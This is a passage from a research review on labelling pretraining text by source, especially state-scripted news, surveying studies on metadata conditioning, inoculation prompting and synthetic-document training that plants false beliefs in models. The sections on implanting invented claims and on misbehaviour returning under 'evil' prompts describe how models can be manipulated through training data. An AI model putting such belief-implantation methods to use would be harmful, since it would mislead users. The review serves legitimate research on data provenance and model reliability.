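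Their tags for topic and for a few broad levels of quality didn't speed up training either. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) then tried a quality scale at least ten times as fine, which raised the average from 46.7 to 47.3. A yes-or-no tag for scripting is the coarsest kind, so a developer shouldn't expect it to save any training time.

Coarse tags can still steer a model's output. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues calculated the model's raw score for each possible next token twice, once with a tag and once without, and combined them:

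score = untagged score + γ × (tagged score − untagged score)

A γ of 0 ignores the tag, 1 applies it normally, and 1.5, the value used in most of the experiments, exaggerates its effect. Topic tags steered the text effectively even though they hadn't made training faster. A negative γ would in principle push an answer away from a state newspaper's version, but the experiments didn't test this.

Tagging can also do harm. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained small models on sequences from 32 artificial grammars. Each grammar resulted from five choices, each between two sets of rules, and the tags revealed none, some or all of these choices. Half of the training sequences had no tag. They then gave each model the start of an untagged sequence and checked whether the model could finish it grammatically.

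| Choices revealed in training | First 5 symbols given | First 10 given | First 25 given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| Three of five | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

The models trained with detailed tags had not learned to work out the grammar from a few symbols. When given more symbols to start from, they caught up or did slightly better. Many political questions are only a few words long, so a model trained on source tags might have similar trouble working out what kind of answer fits. But web text is far more varied than text from 32 grammars, and Fan and colleagues found no such collapse on short prompts.

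At least one developer already tags training data on a large scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model, describes tagging each training example with its content type, language, domain and source. The model first learned to predict the tags along with the text. After about 3.8 trillion tokens, the developers removed the tags from the loss but kept them in the input. Labelling trillions of tokens by source is therefore practical, although these tags don't record whether a newspaper wrote the article it published.

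### Can a model learn which sources to trust?

In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful facts with seven times as much junk text, which sharply reduced how much useful knowledge a model could store. Adding a special token, similar to a domain name, to the useful text reduced this loss. With the token, a model trained on each useful fact 300 times alongside the junk stored about as much as one trained on each fact 100 times without any junk. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can detect which domains are rich in knowledge and prioritize them, and suggest adding domain names to all pretraining text.

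Source labels could protect a model from spam, but they may work less well against state media. A state news agency's website is full of names, dates and figures, so a model that gives more weight to fact-dense sources might give the agency more weight too.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that models resolve conflicts in their training data partly by favouring sources that appear trustworthy. If so, a source tag could help when independent reports contradict a script. It would help much less on subjects where nearly all the available text is scripted, as in the first weeks of Chinese newspaper coverage of COVID-19.

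Models treat some sources as better than others. Gao and colleagues put different domain names before multiple-choice common-sense questions. Their model answered 54.7% correctly with no domain name, 53.6% with 4chan's and 60.9% with a trivia site's. Wikipedia's domain name also made the model's free writing much less toxic.

Giving the right answer for each source is harder. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on English-language news, with or without tags for web address, country and continent. They then asked the models 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures. Each question had two versions that differed only in the country and continent named in the prompt. A model succeeded if its preference moved towards the right answer in both versions.

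The model with 3 billion parameters succeeded on 24.1% of the pairs after tagged training and 21.4% after untagged training. Most of its success therefore came from naming the country in the prompt, and even the better model failed on about three-quarters of the pairs. The pairs were also easy in one respect, because both answers were true in their own countries, whereas a state script and an independent report may make incompatible claims about the same event.

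Tags didn't make up for missing text either. Models trained without one continent's news were worse at predicting that continent's news, whether or not their training text was tagged. Tagging likewise can't restore criticism that censors have kept out of the data.

### Do models believe text marked as false?

A tag could go further and warn the model that a document is untrue. Slocum and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.3 70B on invented claims. Their main method used 40,000 synthetic documents for each claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Some claims were absurd, such as a new law of gravity, and others were plausible, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. They counted the model as believing a claim if it answered as though the claim were true, including on tasks that depended on the claim only indirectly.

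They then put a notice at the top of every document. One version stated that somebody had inserted the document to make models believe something false, and a longer version also listed which parts were false. Both weakened belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on the plausible ones. The model understood the notice, since it readily identified the documents as false when asked about them, but training on them still changed its answers.

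The researchers succeeded with a different instruction, which told the model that the claims were false but that it must pretend to believe them. When they trained the model on conversations with this instruction and later removed it, the model no longer acted on the claims. They think the model had learned to play a role, which did not change its ordinary answers. The same instruction was less effective above documents, where it prevented belief in the absurd claims but only reduced belief in the others.

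This is the strongest evidence against relying on a warning label, though the setting was extreme. Each invented claim filled half of the additional training text, with nothing to contradict it. A script that forty newspapers print is a tiny part of a corpus that may also contain other accounts of the event. A warning might work better, or matter less, when other training text contradicts the claim. A warning would also be the wrong label for true scripts.

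A developer could also write the attribution into the text itself, changing "The harvest was a great success" to "The provincial newspaper reported that the harvest was a great success", so that the model trains on a true statement about a source. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) similarly used a language model to rewrite harmful web pages with explanations and context. They produced over 100 billion tokens this way, so the method is feasible on a large scale. They didn't test it on political claims, and rewriting would erase the original wording, which historians and journalists may want a model to know.

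### Does tagged text leak into untagged answers?

Tagged and untagged text train the same parameters, so a script's content stays out of untagged answers only if the model learns to condition on the tag. The loss function does not enforce this separation.

Slocum and colleagues' main method already included a tag much like MeCo's. They put a meaningless marker before each synthetic document, left the marker out of the loss, and mixed in ordinary web pages. Together, the marker and the web pages mostly stopped the model from raising the invented claims in unrelated conversations, but it still affirmed them when asked. A tag on state scripts might similarly stop a chatbot from volunteering official slogans while leaving its answers to political questions unchanged. The researchers trained the model in English, and it also gave the same false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

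Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, came closer to a clean separation. They tried to train an 8-billion-parameter model to accept any false fact that appeared in a tag and to answer normally when there was no tag. They tested three learning rates, which set how far each training step changes the model. When the tag was present, the model believed the false facts equally at all three rates. Without the tag, belief stayed where it had been before training at the lowest rate, but the model began to believe the false facts at two and four times that rate.

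Separation is therefore possible but fragile, and a developer is unlikely to choose the learning rate for an entire pretraining run to protect one kind of tag. The experiment also tested an easier case than tagging scripts, because its tags stated the false fact in full and the model could read it there. A source tag names only the source, so the model has to store the script's content in its parameters, where untagged prompts can also elicit it.

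Research on *inoculation prompting* points to another weakness. The method trains a model on bad behaviour under an instruction that asks for it, so that it doesn't appear without the instruction. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), one model learned to write insecure code under an instruction describing it as malicious and evil. The model behaved well under ordinary prompts, but the wider misbehaviour that such training can cause returned easily when a prompt called the model evil. It also returned to some degree when a prompt merely mentioned writing code, even secure code.

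Prompts that resemble a tag can thus have some of the tag's effect. If most documents tagged as state scripts are in Chinese and full of official phrases, a question in Chinese that uses those phrases might lead the model to give the scripted answer. The commercial models already gave answers more favourable to China on such questions.

Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that an instruction contains bad behaviour better if it already strongly elicited that behaviour before training. Random strings may be enough for MeCo, but a tag meant to contain scripted claims should probably use words the model associates with official speech.

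Maini and colleagues tagged harmful passages in the training data with a special token, and the finished model avoided continuations in which that token was likely to come next. This requires the model to predict the tag, whereas MeCo leaves the tag out of the loss. The share of attacks that produced harmful output fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, but the drop can't be credited to the tag alone because the model had also trained on filtered data, the rewritten pages and examples of refusals.

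MeCo's final phase creates a further problem for scripted text. If a developer removes all tags for the last 10% of training, the model sees scripts without tags just before training ends, when new text may have the most influence. The developer could easily fix this by leaving detected scripts out of that phase, which combines tagging with a little removal. The model would still have seen those scripts earlier. Scripts that the detector missed would remain untagged throughout.

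Tagging is better than removal when a developer wants a model to know what a state says. Removal is safer when the main aim is to keep a false story out of the model's answers, because even an explicit warning did little to stop models from absorbing plausible claims. None of these experiments compared tagging with removal on real state scripts.

### A label with four fields

The records kept with a corpus can hold more detail than the tag shown to the model. A useful label would separate four kinds of information. The example describes an invented web page that contains part of a script.

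| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Likely origin | Who probably wrote the text, or "unknown" | Provincial propaganda office |
| Kind of copying | Full reprint, shared passage, paraphrase, translation or stock phrases, and where on the page | Shared passage, words 300 to 800 |
| Evidence | What the finding rests on | Same 500 words in 31 newspapers on one day; no leaked order |
| Confidence | A separate probability for the copying and for the origin | Copying 99%, origin 70% |

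The two probabilities are necessary because a 500-word match is almost certain proof of copying but weak evidence of who ordered it. Recording the evidence lets other people challenge the conclusion. If a leaked directive later turns up, someone can raise the attribution probability above 70% without searching the corpus again.

A tag at the top of the page would attribute everything on it to the state, including a reader's comments. A developer could instead place the tag directly before the copied passage and mark where the passage ends.

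A single "propaganda" label could apply to very different documents: an accurate flood warning that newspapers printed on instruction, a false story about biological weapons, a county clerk's notice full of approved phrases, and an article that quotes a communiqué to criticise it. A model learns what a label means partly from the text that follows it, so this mixture might teach it to doubt flood warnings, or that text labelled "propaganda" is often true.

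A missing label can mislead too if nobody has searched for the scripts of the government concerned. Each record should therefore distinguish "checked, nothing found" from "not checked".

The model doesn't need to see the full record. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues found that combining web addresses with fine quality scores worked no better than using either alone. In the earlier paper, adding coarse quality scores to the addresses removed the addresses' benefit. A short tag with the likely origin and the kind of copying is a reasonable starting point. Developers could use the full record to change the tag, or the confidence it requires, for the next model.

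### Who could supply the labels?

Corpus builders are in the best position to start labelling text by source, because they usually have each page's web address and crawl date. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend keeping this information during cleaning, and found that the web address alone gave most of the benefit of their tags. But an address identifies the site, not the author, and most of the CulturaX matches came from outside the known government and news domains. Builders could add much more by also saving the addresses and dates of the copies they delete. Anyone could then see, for example, that a surviving page had thirty other copies from the same day.

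Publishers know more about where their articles came from, including whether a story arrived from an agency, a company or a ministry. But outlets that print scripts under orders have little freedom to say so, and even French outlets seldom named the competitors they copied. News agencies have a better reason to cooperate, since labels could help them show who uses their work. An agency could publish MinHash signatures of its stories, which would help builders recognise syndicated text without access to the stories.

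Content credentials are signed records that show who issued a file and how it has changed. A valid signature would make it hard to pass off a forged article as the work of a real newspaper. It wouldn't reveal that an article was scripted, because a newspaper can truthfully sign an article that a ministry ordered it to print. The signature also tends to be lost when somebody pastes the words into another page or a pipeline extracts plain text from the file.

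Researchers can fill in the origin field where they have reference sets or leaked orders. They could use Waight and colleagues' collection to label many Chinese articles, though the confidence field should show that many of these are predicted rather than confirmed scripts. The studies discussed here include no comparable collection for most countries.

Legally required disclosures are much less detailed. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, and the European Commission's template includes a list of the domains that supplied the most scraped text. Outsiders can learn from this list that a state broadcaster's website was a major source. But it describes the corpus as a whole, so nobody can use it to tag individual documents.
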